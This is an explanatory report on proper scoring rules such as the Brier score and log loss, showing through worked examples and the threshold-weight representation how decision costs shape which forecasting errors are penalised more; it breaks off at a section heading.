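# Whether proper scoring rules such as log loss and the Brier score can express that some errors matter more than others

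## What a proper scoring rule is, and what makes one error worse than another

A scoring rule is a formula for grading probability forecasts. It takes the probability a forecaster stated and the outcome that followed, and gives a number. In this report the number is always a penalty, so lower is better. Meteorologists developed scoring rules to judge weather forecasts, economists use them to draw out what people believe, and statisticians use them to fit models to data. The public forecasting site Good Judgment Open grades its users with the Brier score, and Metaculus, another such site, uses the logarithmic score, also known as log loss.

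A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster minimizes her expected penalty by stating the probability she believes. Otherwise she would have a reason to misstate it, which would make her forecasts less useful. People who rely on forecasts usually mind some errors more than others. A doctor, for example, would rather send several healthy patients for a scan than send one patient home with a tumour. Whether a proper scoring rule can express such a preference depends on what "this error matters more" means. The phrase has at least five meanings, and proper scoring rules cannot express all of them.

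### The Brier score and log loss

Take an event that either happens or doesn't, such as rain tomorrow. Write p for the probability the forecaster holds (her belief), q for the probability she states (her report), and y for the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. The two best-known penalties are:

- Brier score: (q − y)²
- Log loss: −ln q if the event occurs, −ln(1 − q) if it does not

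A forecaster who reports a probability of 0.7 receives a Brier penalty of 0.09 if the event occurs and 0.49 if it doesn't. Her log loss is 0.357 if it occurs and 1.204 if it doesn't. The Brier score never exceeds 1, but log loss has no upper limit and is infinite when a forecaster gives probability 0 to an event that then occurs.

She does not know the outcome when she makes her report, so she has to weigh the two possible penalties by her own belief. If S(q, 1) is the penalty when the event occurs and S(q, 0) the penalty when it does not, her expected penalty is

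p · S(q, 1) + (1 − p) · S(q, 0).

Suppose she believes that the chance of rain is 0.3. These are the penalties she faces for four possible reports:

| Report q | Brier if it rains | Brier if it stays dry | Expected Brier | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.765 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.611 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.950 |

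A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.3 gets the lowest expected penalty under both formulas by reporting 0.3. Reporting 0.5 instead raises the expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.25 on the Brier score and from 0.611 to 0.693 on log loss.

A scoring rule is *proper* if, whatever the forecaster's belief p, no report q has a lower expected penalty than q = p. It is *strictly proper* if every other report has a higher expected penalty. The Brier score and log loss are both strictly proper.

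Some reasonable-looking penalties are not proper. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) give one as an exercise, the absolute error |y − q|, which is the Brier score without the square. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.3, her expected absolute error is 0.3 + 0.4q, which is smallest at q = 0. She therefore has an incentive to be overconfident, because she expects a penalty of 0.42 if she reports her true belief and 0.30 if she claims that rain is impossible.

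The zero-one score is proper but not strictly proper. It penalises a forecaster by 1 when the outcome she called more likely fails to happen. If she believes an event has probability 0.3, her expected penalty is 0.3 for any report below 0.5, and no other report does better. Reporting 0.3 is therefore optimal, but so is reporting 0.01. She has no reason to lie about which side of 0.5 her belief is on, but the score doesn't reward her for reporting it any more precisely.

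Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Glenn Brier with first posing the problem, in 1950, of a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score in 1952, and John McCarthy gave the first clear statement of propriety in 1956. According to Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, the word "proper" apparently came from Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy in 1968. Some of the literature, including Gneiting and Raftery's paper, treats scores as rewards instead of penalties, which reverses the signs.

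### What a misreport costs

The table shows which report minimizes the expected penalty and how much the forecaster expects to lose by reporting something else. That loss is the *excess expected penalty*, defined as the expected penalty of reporting q when one believes p, minus the expected penalty of reporting p. Later sections are mostly about this loss.

For the Brier score a few lines of algebra suffice. The expected penalty is

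p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (p − q)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) contains no q, so no report can change it. It is the penalty that an honest forecaster expects simply because the event is uncertain, and at p = 0.3 it equals 0.21. What remains, (p − q)², is the excess. This also proves that the Brier score is strictly proper, since a square is zero only when p = q. (Brier's original formula, which extends to any number of outcomes, adds up a square for each outcome. With two outcomes it comes to twice the figures given here.)

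For log loss the same subtraction gives

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

a quantity that information theorists call the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the report from the belief. It too is zero when q = p and positive otherwise.

Suppose the forecaster who believes 0.3 reports either 0.5 or 0.1, an error of 0.2 in either direction. The Brier excess is 0.04 for both reports. The log-loss excess is 0.082 for the report of 0.5 and 0.154 for the report of 0.1, nearly double. Both rules are strictly proper, so her expected loss is lowest under each when she reports 0.3, but they penalize other reports differently. Because propriety fixes the location of the minimum, only the shape of the excess can express a preference among errors.

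### The curve behind every proper rule

How much room is there? A theorem gives the exact answer, and it has a simple picture in the two-outcome case.

The curve H(p) gives the penalty an honest forecaster expects when she believes an event has probability p. For the Brier score, H(p) = p(1 − p), an arch that rises from 0 when she is certain to 0.25 at p = 0.5. For log loss, H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), the Shannon entropy, which is a taller arch that peaks at 0.693.

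If the report q is held fixed while the forecaster's belief p varies, the expected penalty p · S(q, 1) + (1 − p) · S(q, 0) is a straight line in p. Its height at p = 0 is the penalty when the event does not occur, and its height at p = 1 is the penalty when it does. Each report has its own line. Under the Brier score, for example, the line for the report 0.5 is flat at height 0.25.

Propriety means that the line for report q touches the arch at p = q and never dips below it. If the line dipped below the arch at some belief, a forecaster with that belief would expect a lower loss from reporting q than from telling the truth. A curve that lies under all of its own touching lines is concave, meaning that it never bends upwards, so every proper rule has a concave curve.

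The reverse holds as well, and this is the useful half. Draw any concave curve over the interval from 0 to 1. At each q, draw the tangent and read off its height at the two edges. Those heights are the penalties of a proper scoring rule:

S(q, 1) = H(q) + (1 − q)H′(q)

S(q, 0) = H(q) − qH′(q)

where H′ is the slope. Put in H(q) = q(1 − q), whose slope is 1 − 2q, and the edges come out at (1 − q)² and q², which is the Brier score again.

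Gneiting and Raftery prove the theorem for forecasts of any kind, with a mild condition to exclude problematic infinities, building on earlier versions by McCarthy and by Leonard Savage. They treat scores as rewards, so their curve is this one turned upside down, and the theorem is usually stated as saying that proper scoring rules correspond to *convex* functions. Strictly proper rules correspond to strictly convex functions, which have no straight stretches. The curve for the zero-one score, by contrast, is a tent with two straight sides meeting at 0.5. A single line touches the whole of one side, so all reports on that side get the same score.

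The designer of a proper scoring rule therefore chooses only a curve, which can have any concave shape. The curve's tangents determine the penalties both for events that happen and for events that don't, so choosing one set of penalties fixes the other, up to a constant. The curve need not be symmetric about 0.5, though the standard examples are, and Winkler argued in the 1990s that symmetric rules do not always reward forecasting skill appropriately.

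The excess expected penalty also has a place in the picture. It is the vertical gap, at the forecaster's belief, between the line for her report and the arch. Where the arch bends sharply the gap opens quickly, and small misreports are expensive. (The next section gives this bend a practical meaning, as a weight on decisions.)

### What propriety leaves open

A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster no reason to misreport her beliefs, but it does not ensure that those beliefs are well informed. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and a forecaster who knows only this says 0.3 every morning. She is honest and also calibrated, which means that it rains on 30% of the days to which she gives a 30% chance of rain. Her average Brier penalty is 0.21. A colleague who can read a pressure chart says 0.9 on a quarter of the days and 0.1 on the rest, and is right about both frequencies. His average penalty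 is 0.09, lower than hers because he has more information about each day's weather.

A forecaster can also be honest and wrong. If she believes 0.3 about events that happen 80% of the time, she expects a Brier penalty of 0.21 but averages 0.41 in the long run. Someone who knew the true frequency would average 0.16. The difference between these averages, 0.25, is the excess formula again, (0.8 − 0.3)², with the true frequency in place of the belief. The same formula therefore applies to errors between a belief and the world and to errors between a report and a belief. *Proper Scoring Rules* covers the first in an exercise on why a forecaster with the true probability beats a rival with a false one in the long run, and the second in an exercise on why a forecaster tempted to misreport should resist.

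Propriety also assumes that the forecaster cares only about her expected penalty. If she gains by alarming or soothing her audience, she may accept a worse score to do so.

Proper rules can also disagree about which of two imperfect forecasters is better. Suppose the true frequency is again 0.3, and one forecaster always says 0.5 while another always says 0.12. The second does better on the Brier score, with an excess of 0.032 against 0.040, but the first does better on log loss, with 0.082 against 0.115. These are long-run averages, so more data would not resolve the disagreement. Waghmare and Ziegel report that, in general, different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data. They regard this as unsurprising and unavoidable, and conclude that whoever compares forecasters must choose the rule with the application in mind. This could be seen as a defect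 in the whole approach, but if all proper rules ranked all forecasters alike, choosing between them could not express a preference among errors. A later section looks at how often the choice changes a result in practice.

### Five meanings of "this error matters more"

When the head of a flood agency tells her forecasters that some errors matter more than others, she might mean any of the following. A scoring rule that suits one meaning may be useless or harmful for another.

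She might mean the kind of error. It is a miss if the agency leaves a town in place and the river floods, and a false alarm if it evacuates the town and the river stays within its banks. She may think one miss is as bad as nineteen false alarms. A report of 0.3 is neither until somebody acts on it or fails to, so this preference is about decisions, and turning it into a penalty on probabilities takes some work. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a 2005 manuscript in which Andreas Buja, Werner Stuetzle and Yi Shen argued that scoring rules for yes-or-no events should fit how bad the two kinds of error are relative to each other.

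Or she might mean the *size* of the error in probability. If a forecaster's evidence supports 0.3, saying 0.9 is worse than saying 0.4. Under every strictly proper rule, the further a report is from the belief on a given side, the higher its expected penalty. The rules differ in how fast the excess grows, where the excess is the expected penalty beyond that of reporting the belief itself. Under the Brier score, doubling the error quadruples the excess. The rules also differ in whether the same distance counts equally everywhere on the scale. Saying 0.01 when one believes 0.06 is an error of five percentage points, and so is saying 0.50 when one believes 0.55. The agency may care far more about the first error, since it makes a risk worth insuring against look negligible. The Brier excess is 0.0025 in both cases, while the log-loss excess is about 0.059 in the first and 0.005 in the second.

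Third, she may mean that some forecasting questions matter more than others. If one river runs through a city and another through empty pasture, she wants forecasters to get the city river right even if their forecasts for the pasture river are worse. This preference is about which river matters more, and it doesn't determine whether forecasting too high is worse than forecasting too low on either one.

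She may also want to weight forecasts by *outcome*, deciding at the end of the year that those for days with a flood should count ten times as much as those for days without one. People remember the flood days, and Waghmare and Ziegel note that in risk management and severe weather forecasting some outcomes have far greater consequences for the user than others. Weighting by outcome is different from assigning a cost to misses, even though a miss can only happen on a day with a flood. The cost depends on what the agency did that day, whereas the weight multiplies the penalty for whatever probability the forecaster stated, once the outcome is known. This changes the forecast that an honest forecaster would want to give, as a section below explains.

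Finally, when there are more than two possible outcomes, she might care *which wrong answer received the probability*. Suppose the possible outcomes are no flood, a minor flood and a major flood, and a major flood arrives. Two forecasters both gave it a probability of 0.6. One put the remaining 0.4 on a minor flood, so people who listened to him at least had sandbags. The other put it on no flood. Log loss is 0.511 for both, because it depends only on the probability given to what actually happened. The Brier score, summed over the three outcomes, is 0.32 for both, because swapping the probabilities of the two wrong answers doesn't change the sum.

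Not everybody thinks a scoring rule should reward near misses. José Bernardo argued in 1979 that a scientist's final conclusions should be judged only by the probability she gave to a small interval around the truth. Gneiting and Raftery call that "subject to debate" and point out that atmospheric scientists had already proposed rules that give some credit for probability close to the truth. Both positions seem defensible, for different purposes. A flood agency plainly needs a rule that rewards near misses, but a scientist who wants to know which of several theories is right may not.

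### Weighting the questions

Of these five preferences, the one about questions is easy to settle. Attach to each question a positive number c, its *question weight*, and multiply the penalty on that question by c. The forecaster's expected penalty becomes

c · [p · S(q, 1) + (1 − p) · S(q, 0)],

and whichever q makes the bracket smallest also makes c times the bracket smallest. That is the whole proof. A proper rule stays proper, and a strictly proper rule stays strictly proper.

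The argument extends to a set of questions with different weights. The total penalty is a sum, and each report appears only in the term for its own question, so the forecaster minimises her expected total by being honest on every one. *The geometry of proper scoring rules* (Dawid, 2007) states the general result that multiplying a rule by c leaves the best reports unchanged and multiplies the excess expected penalty for any other report by c. If the city river has weight 10 and the pasture river weight 1, being off by 0.2 adds 0.4 to the expected Brier penalty for the city river and 0.04 for the pasture river. The forecaster still does best by being honest about both, but an extra hour of study is likely to reduce her expected penalty much more if she spends it on the city river, which is presumably what the head of the agency wanted. Weights can also change which of two forecasters scores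 better if one understands the city river and the other the pasture river, which seems right too.

Dawid's result also covers adding to the penalty an amount that depends only on the outcome. Suppose every forecaster's penalty goes up by 5 points whenever there is a flood. A forecaster's best report is unchanged, because nothing she says affects the extra points. But the extra points also don't make one error worse than another, since a forecaster who said 0.9 and one who said 0.1 both get them. Making an error matter more requires multiplying the penalty, and there are limits on what the multiplier can depend on.

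In practice this means fixing the weight before anyone knows the report or the outcome. The weight may depend on anything already known at that point, such as the river, the season, or the number of people living downstream, but not on the report. Suppose an agency wants to emphasize high forecasts, so it weights each forecast by the reported probability q. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.3 has an expected Brier penalty of 0.063 if she reports 0.3. If she reports 0, the weight is 0 and so is her penalty. Forecasters therefore have a reason never to make a high forecast.

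The weight must not depend on the outcome either, but such dependence can be hard to spot. Meteorologists often report a *skill score*, which compares the forecaster's average penalty with that of a reference forecast, typically one based on historical frequencies. For the Brier score, the skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's average penalty to the reference's. The reference's penalty depends on what happened, so the division rescales the forecaster's penalty by an amount that is unknown until the outcomes are in.

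An extreme case with a single forecast shows how much this can matter. If the historical frequency is 0.1, the reference forecast's penalty is 0.81 if the event occurs and 0.01 if it does not. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.3 and reports q therefore has a penalty ratio of (1 − q)²/0.81 if the event occurs and q²/0.01 if it does not. Her expected ratio is about 6.5 if she reports 0.3, but about 0.37 if she reports 0.005, which is close to the best she can do. Although she thinks the event is three times as likely as history suggests, she can expect a better skill score by reporting that it is almost impossible.

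Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. They add that Murphy (1973) found, for the Brier skill score, that the gain from hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. With thousands of forecasts, no single outcome changes the reference forecast's average score by much, so the divisor is close to a constant fixed in advance. The practical harm may therefore be slight in a large verification exercise but serious in a small one.

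If the weights are fixed beforehand, a proper scoring rule can express any view about which questions matter most. This does not yet help the doctor, because the weights don't change the balance between misses and false alarms. If she gives a cancer forecast ten times the weight of a forecast about a sprained ankle, both kinds of error about cancer count ten times as much.

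## How a table of costs becomes a scoring rule

A doctor who minds a missed tumour more than a needless scan cares about a forecast only because it can change whether she orders the scan. One way to grade the forecast is therefore to act on it and score it by how costly that action proves once the outcome is known. This gives a proper scoring rule, however unequal the costs are. For yes-or-no events, every proper scoring rule is also, in effect, a sum or average of rules made this way.

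### Charging the forecaster for the decision

Write L(a, y) for the loss that results when somebody takes action a and the outcome is y. For a reported probability q, find the action with the lowest expected loss,

q · L(a, 1) + (1 − q) · L(a, 0).

Statisticians call it the *Bayes act* for q. Write it as a(q), and let the forecaster's penalty be the loss from that action:

S(q, y) = L(a(q), y).

If a forecaster believes p but reports q, her expected loss is that of a(q) under p. Reporting p gives her a(p), and no action has a lower expected loss under p, so the rule is proper.

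The argument holds whatever the costs are, even if the forecaster disagrees with them, as long as they determine her score. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, give the construction for any number of outcomes and any set of actions, and remark that it turns almost any decision problem into a proper scoring rule. The construction does require each forecast to have a best action. If two actions tie for best, the designer has to specify beforehand which counts as the response, but either choice leaves the rule proper.

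The construction can also turn an improper scoring rule into a proper one. If we treat the absolute error |a − y| as the loss from naming a number a, the best number to name is 0 for any belief below 0.5 and 1 for any belief above it, so the forecaster's penalty becomes the zero-one score. The construction leaves the squared error, which is the Brier score, unchanged because the best number to name is then the belief itself.

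Rules made this way are usually not *strictly* proper. All reports that lead to the same action get the same penalty, and most decisions offer only a few actions. If the doctor can only scan or not scan, her costs divide the probabilities from 0 to 1 into two ranges, and the forecaster has no reason to be precise within either. When there are more than two outcomes, even infinitely many actions may not make the rule strictly proper. Grünwald and Dawid give the example of guessing a quantity under squared-error loss, where the best guess is the mean. If the quantity is tomorrow's rainfall, a forecaster who is certain of 10 mm and one who thinks 0 mm and 20 mm are equally likely both lead to a guess of 10 mm, so they get the same penalty however much rain falls.

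### Alice's umbrella

The philosopher Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*, works through the two-outcome case with a woman called Alice, who is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Her losses are:

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 1 | 2 |
| Leave it at home | 4 | 0 |

Alice loses at least 1 if it rains, whatever she does. Levinstein subtracts that 1 from the rain column, which leaves her best action unchanged. The remaining losses are 3 for a miss (being caught in the rain without an umbrella) and 2 for a false alarm (carrying one needlessly).

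If Alice believes that the chance of rain is p, she expects to lose 2(1 − p) with the umbrella and 3p without it. The two are equal at p = 2/5, so her decision threshold is 0.4. The general formula t = 1/(1 + k) gives the same answer, since a miss costs 1.5 times as much as a false alarm. Someone who forecasts rain for Alice, and pays for her decisions, therefore faces this rule:

| Report | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry |
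|---|---|---|
| 0.4 or below | 3 | 0 |
| Above 0.4 | 0 | 2 |

Each penalty changes only once, in a single jump, as the reported probability rises from 0 to 1. If the forecaster believes the probability is 0.7 and reports 0.7, Alice takes the umbrella and the expected penalty is 0.6. If the forecaster reports 0.3 instead, Alice leaves it at home and the expected penalty is 2.1. A report of 0.01 would also give 2.1, and a report of 0.41 would give 0.6, the same as the honest report.

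Levinstein then divides the costs by their total, 5, which gives 3/5 for a miss and 2/5 for a false alarm. These equal 1 − t and t, as they do for any choice between two actions where one is better if the event occurs and the other is better if it doesn't. Two numbers describe any such choice. The threshold t depends on the ratio of the two costs, and the *stakes* W are their sum. A miss costs (1 − t)W and a false alarm costs tW. The flood agency that considers one miss as bad as nineteen false alarms has a threshold of 0.05 and, if a false alarm counts as 1, stakes of 20.

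The excess expected penalty of such a rule is zero if the belief p and the report q lie on the same side of t. Otherwise it is W times the distance from the belief to the threshold, |p − t|. For example, if p is above t and q is below it, the forecaster expects a penalty of p(1 − t)W, whereas reporting p would have given her an expected penalty of (1 − p)tW. The difference is (p − t)W. In the umbrella case this is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, the difference between the expected penalties of 2.1 and 0.6.

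*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) calls these step-shaped penalties *elementary scoring rules*. With t = 1/2, the elementary rule is the zero-one score, up to a constant factor. Other values of t give misses and false alarms unequal weight, so a single step can express a preference like the doctor's if she only ever faces one decision.

### Longer lists of actions

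Real decisions often have more than two options. Alice might wear a raincoat or stay indoors. Levinstein deals with this by asking only whether she takes the umbrella, and lumping everything else together as not taking it. It is also possible to keep the whole list. Imagine that the doctor has three options, with these losses:

| | No tumour | Tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Send the patient home | 0 | 20 |
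| Scan | 1 | 1 |
| Operate at once | 5 | 0 |

If p is the probability of a tumour, sending the patient home has an expected loss of 20p, scanning has a constant loss of 1, and operating at once has an expected loss of 5(1 − p). Sending the patient home is therefore best when p is below 0.05, scanning is best between 0.05 and 0.8, and operating is best above 0.8. The table is the sum of two umbrella problems, one for each threshold. The first has threshold 0.05 and stakes 20, so a miss adds a loss of 19 and a false alarm adds 1. The second has threshold 0.8 and stakes 5, so a miss adds 1 and a false alarm adds 4.

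We can check this against the table. If a patient has a tumour, a forecast below 0.05 is on the wrong side of both thresholds, so the penalty is 19 + 1 = 20. A forecast between the thresholds is on the wrong side of only the second, so the penalty is 1, and a forecast above both has a penalty of 0. For a healthy patient, the penalties for the same three ranges are 0, 1 and 1 + 4 = 5. All six numbers match the table.

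A cost table with any finite number of actions can be reduced to a set of thresholds, each with its own stakes, plus losses that depend only on the outcome. The thresholds are the probabilities of the event at which the best action changes. An action that is never best has no effect on the scoring rule.

### Averaging over many decisions

A forecast may also serve decisions that nobody has specified yet. Alice may know that she will have to act on her belief about rain, but not whether she will be deciding about an umbrella, a picnic or a bet. To find her expected loss from being wrong, she can still multiply the step-shaped penalty for each possible decision by the probability that she will face it, and add up the results. The total is proper for the same reason as a weighted set of questions, because reporting her true belief minimises the expected value of every term.

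Each decision is weighted by its probability multiplied by its stakes. In one of Levinstein's examples, Alice thinks she is equally likely to face a decision with threshold 1/2 and stakes 1 or one with threshold 2/3 and stakes 15. The weights are 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and 0.5 × 15 = 7.5. If her belief is 0.1 above the higher threshold but she acts on a number just below it, she expects to lose 0.75. If she makes the same error at the lower threshold, she expects to lose 0.05.

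The same arithmetic applies to a group of people who each know which decision they face. The weight at a threshold then describes how many people have that threshold, instead of how likely one person is to meet it. *Forecasting Conditional Probabilities of Binary Outcomes under Misspecification* (Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger, 2015) gives the example of a public storm forecast for a coastal town. A fisherman caught at sea may lose his equipment or his life, but if he stays ashore needlessly he loses only a day's catch, so he might have a threshold of 0.25. A restaurant owner has a threshold of 0.75, because a needless storm warning leaves her short of staff on a good day, while a surprise storm sends tourists indoors to eat. At a forecast of 0.5, the fisherman stays in port and the restaurant owner hires her full staff.

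As the number of thresholds grows, the steps get narrower and the rule distinguishes more finely between reports. Five thresholds are enough to see where this leads. Put them at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, each with a weight of 0.4, and let the forecaster report 0.4. If the event occurs, her report was too low for the thresholds at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so her penalty is

0.4 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.36.

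If it does not occur, she gave false alarms at 0.1 and 0.3, and her penalty is

0.4 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.16.

Those are exactly the Brier penalties for a report of 0.4. A report of 0.45 gets the same 0.36 and 0.16 because no threshold lies between the two reports, but its Brier penalties would be about 0.30 and 0.20. With fifty evenly spaced thresholds, each range of reports that get the same penalties is a tenth as wide. As the number of thresholds increases further, these ranges shrink toward zero and the rule approaches the Brier score.

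### The threshold formula

Replace the list of weights by a function w(t), the threshold weight, which is never negative and which shows how much decisions near threshold t count. The sums become integrals:

S(q, 1) = ∫ (1 − t) w(t) dt, taken from q to 1

S(q, 0) = ∫ t w(t) dt, taken from 0 to q

The forecaster is penalized for a miss at every threshold above her report if the event occurs, and for a false alarm at every threshold below it if the event doesn't occur.

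Every such formula gives a proper rule, so a designer can turn any set of decision costs into one. The theorem's more surprising half is that every proper rule for a yes-or-no event has this form, apart from amounts that depend only on the outcome and some uninteresting cases with infinite penalties. Every proper rule therefore corresponds to some set of decision costs.

The result grew out of school testing. Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, wanted students to put probabilities on the answers to a test question, with marks that would reward a student only for stating what she believed. For questions with two possible answers, they found the necessary and sufficient condition for such marks and a way to generate an unlimited number of scoring systems that meet it. According to Elliott and colleagues, the 1966 condition relates the slopes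 of the two penalties, and the integral form came later, from Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*. Schervish wanted to compare forecasters on their past record, and he proved that his method includes all proper scoring rules and all simple two-decision problems as special cases.

The slope condition gives a short proof that every smooth proper rule has a weight function. The version here follows *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024), with penalties in place of rewards. Write S₁(q) and S₀(q) for the penalties when the event does and does not occur. A forecaster who believes t has the expected penalty t · S₁(q) + (1 − t) · S₀(q), and propriety puts its minimum at q = t. At a minimum the slope is zero, so

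t · S₁′(t) + (1 − t) · S₀′(t) = 0.

Rearranging gives

S₀′(t) / t = −S₁′(t) / (1 − t).

If w(t) is this common value, then S₀ rises at rate t · w(t) and S₁ falls at rate (1 − t) · w(t). Integrating these rates gives the formula.

We still need to show that w is never negative. Adding the two rates gives w(t) = S₀′(t) − S₁′(t), so w is the rate at which the gap S₀ − S₁ grows as the report rises. For any two probabilities q < r, a forecaster who believes q must not expect to gain by reporting r, and one who believes r must not expect to gain by reporting q. Adding the inequalities for these two conditions and simplifying shows that the gap is at least as large at r as at q, so w cannot be negative.

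The slope condition can also be used to test whether a rule is proper. Under the absolute error, S₁(q) = 1 − q and S₀(q) = q. The first penalty would require a weight of 1/(1 − t) and the second a weight of 1/t, which agree only at t = 1/2. The rule is improper because no single weight function fits both penalties. If a designer wants to keep the penalty 1 − q for events that occur, Elliott and colleagues show which score for events that don't occur would make the rule proper. Written as a penalty, that score is −q − ln(1 − q), which has no upper limit, unlike the q it replaces.

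Rules with jumps, such as Alice's, have no slope at the jump. Schervish's general theorem covers them by letting w put a lump of weight on a single threshold. Alice's rule has all 5 units of its weight at 0.4.

### What a misreport costs, threshold by threshold

The excess expected penalty now has a concrete meaning. At each threshold between the belief p and the report q, the forecaster causes a decision that she herself thinks mistaken, and she expects to lose |p − t| on it for each unit of weight. At every other threshold the decision is the same as if she had told the truth. So the excess is

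∫ |p − t| w(t) dt, taken over the thresholds between p and q.

With w = 2, a belief of 0.3 and a report of 0.5, the integral is 0.04, which equals the Brier excess (p − q)². A designer can penalize some errors more than others by changing w. For example, adding weight between 0.02 and 0.1 raises the expected penalty for a misreport whenever part of that range lies between the belief and the report, but the honest report still has the lowest expected penalty.

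When a proper rule is drawn as a concave curve H, w measures how sharply the curve bends. In a decision problem, each action contributes a straight line, and the curve follows whichever line is lowest. Alice's curve is 3p up to p = 0.4 and 2(1 − p) after that, with a peak of 1.2. At the peak, the slope drops from 3 to −2, a fall of 5, which equals her stakes. When thresholds are spread over the whole interval, the slope falls gradually, and w(t) is minus the second derivative of H at t. For the Brier score, H(p) = p(1 − p), so w(t) is 2 for every t.

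Reid and Williamson (2009) apply the representation to machine learning in *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* and argue that the weight function is more intuitive to work with than the curve. It is also less ambiguous, because curves that differ only by an added straight line share one weight function. Adding the line changes the penalties by amounts that depend only on the outcome, so these curves all describe the same preferences among errors.

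### Recovering the Brier score and log loss

Put w(t) = 2 into the two integrals:

S(q, 1) = ∫ 2(1 − t) dt from q to 1 = (1 − q)²

S(q, 0) = ∫ 2t dt from 0 to q = q²

This is the Brier score. Now put w(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)). In the first integral the factor 1 − t cancels, and in the second the factor t does:

S(q, 1) = ∫ (1/t) dt from q to 1 = −ln q

S(q, 0) = ∫ 1/(1 − t) dt from 0 to q = −ln(1 − q)

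This is log loss. Its total weight is infinite, since 1/(t(1 − t)) grows without limit towards both ends, but the penalty stays finite for any report strictly between 0 and 1. (Authors differ over constant factors. Elliott and colleagues pair the weight 1 with half the Brier score, while Dimitriadis and colleagues double each elementary rule, so that a uniform weight of 1 gives the whole of it.)

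Levinstein describes a bet for which the Brier score is exactly the right penalty. A ticket pays $2 if the event occurs and nothing otherwise, and its price is equally likely to be any amount between $0 and $2. A person who believes the event has a probability of 0.4 buys the ticket if it costs less than $0.80. If the event occurs, she regrets the profit she missed whenever the price was above $0.80. Averaged over all possible prices, that regret is $0.36. If the event doesn't occur, she regrets what she paid whenever the price was below $0.80, and the average over all prices is $0.16. Her Brier penalty is thus the amount she should expect to lose before the price is known, compared with someone who knew the outcome.

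The weights for log loss and the Brier score therefore correspond to quite different collections of decisions, although both scores treat misses and false alarms symmetrically overall. A user whose decisions match neither collection can choose another w.

### How to read the weight

In Levinstein's account, w(t) is the probability density of facing a decision with threshold t, multiplied by the average stakes of such a decision. Only this product affects the penalty, so a hundred decisions about parking tickets can have the same weight as one decision about a house, if they all share a threshold and the house decision has a hundred times the stakes of each parking ticket decision. Somebody who knows only the scoring rule therefore can't tell whether a range of thresholds has a high weight because decisions there are common or because their stakes are high.

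The weight function w is specific to each event. Alice's decisions about rain cluster around different thresholds from her decisions about fire insurance, and Levinstein expects a rational person to score beliefs about the two with different rules. Question weights, which can make one river count ten times as much as another, are a special case. The designer multiplies w by the same number at every threshold.

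A scoring rule is strictly proper only if every interval of thresholds, however short, has some weight. A w that is positive almost everywhere ensures this. If w is zero between 0.5 and 0.6, no decision depends on where in that range the report falls, so a forecaster who believes 0.52 can say 0.58 without worsening their expected score. Levinstein points out that anyone who thinks they could face a decision at any threshold, however unlikely, will arrive at a strictly proper rule.

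Strictness alone gives a forecaster only a weak incentive to report her exact belief. The flood agency with threshold 0.05 and stakes 20 could make its step-shaped rule strictly proper by adding a hundredth of the Brier score. A forecaster who believes the probability of a flood is 0.3 would then lose a little over 5 in expectation by reporting 0.04, which would leave the town unevacuated, but only 0.0036 by reporting 0.9. If the agency wants forecasters to take care over the difference between 0.3 and 0.9, it has to give errors in that range substantial weight in the rule. It has a reason to do so if other people also use the forecasts.

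### The assumptions behind this reading

Every proper rule has a weight function, and this mathematical result needs no assumptions about anyone's behaviour. Interpreting the weight as a description of decisions does require assumptions, as does building a rule from a table of costs and expecting it to represent those costs. Levinstein lists several of these assumptions.

Levinstein assumes that the decision maker minimises expected loss, using a single probability for the event and a single scale for the losses. A person who refuses to give one number for the chance of rain, or who avoids risk in ways that expected loss doesn't capture, has no well-defined threshold. He leaves open whether the theorem holds in such cases.

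The action must not affect the event. Carrying an umbrella doesn't cause rain, but bribing a boss may well lead to a promotion, and Levinstein points out that the probability of promotion differs from its probability given a bribe. The flood agency has the same problem if it can open a sluice upstream as well as evacuate the town. Opening the sluice, unlike evacuating, changes whether the river floods, so a single flood forecast isn't enough to decide whether to open it.

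Levinstein makes two further assumptions for simplicity. The first is that the belief doesn't affect the event. This is safe for coins and weather, but much less safe for a published forecast that a bank will fail, since depositors who read it may withdraw their money. The second is that people attach no value to the belief itself, such as the pleasure of thinking that their colleagues like them.

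The table must also assign costs to the right event. Alice might want her umbrella in snow as well as in rain. Her decision then depends on whether there is rain or snow, and a table with columns for rain and no rain misdescribes it. If she doesn't mind drizzle, the relevant event is heavier rain. Levinstein says he has no general answer to how finely a person should divide the possibilities, though he leans towards the finest division she can think in.

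Using the same w in both integrals also requires that the decisions people face carry no information about the event. Suppose well-informed bookmakers offer Alice cheap bets on rain mainly on days when they know it will stay dry. Low thresholds are then more common on dry days than on wet ones. The two integrals would need different weights, the slopes would no longer match, and the average cost of her decisions would not be a proper score for her forecasts.

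## The preferences already built into the Brier score and log loss

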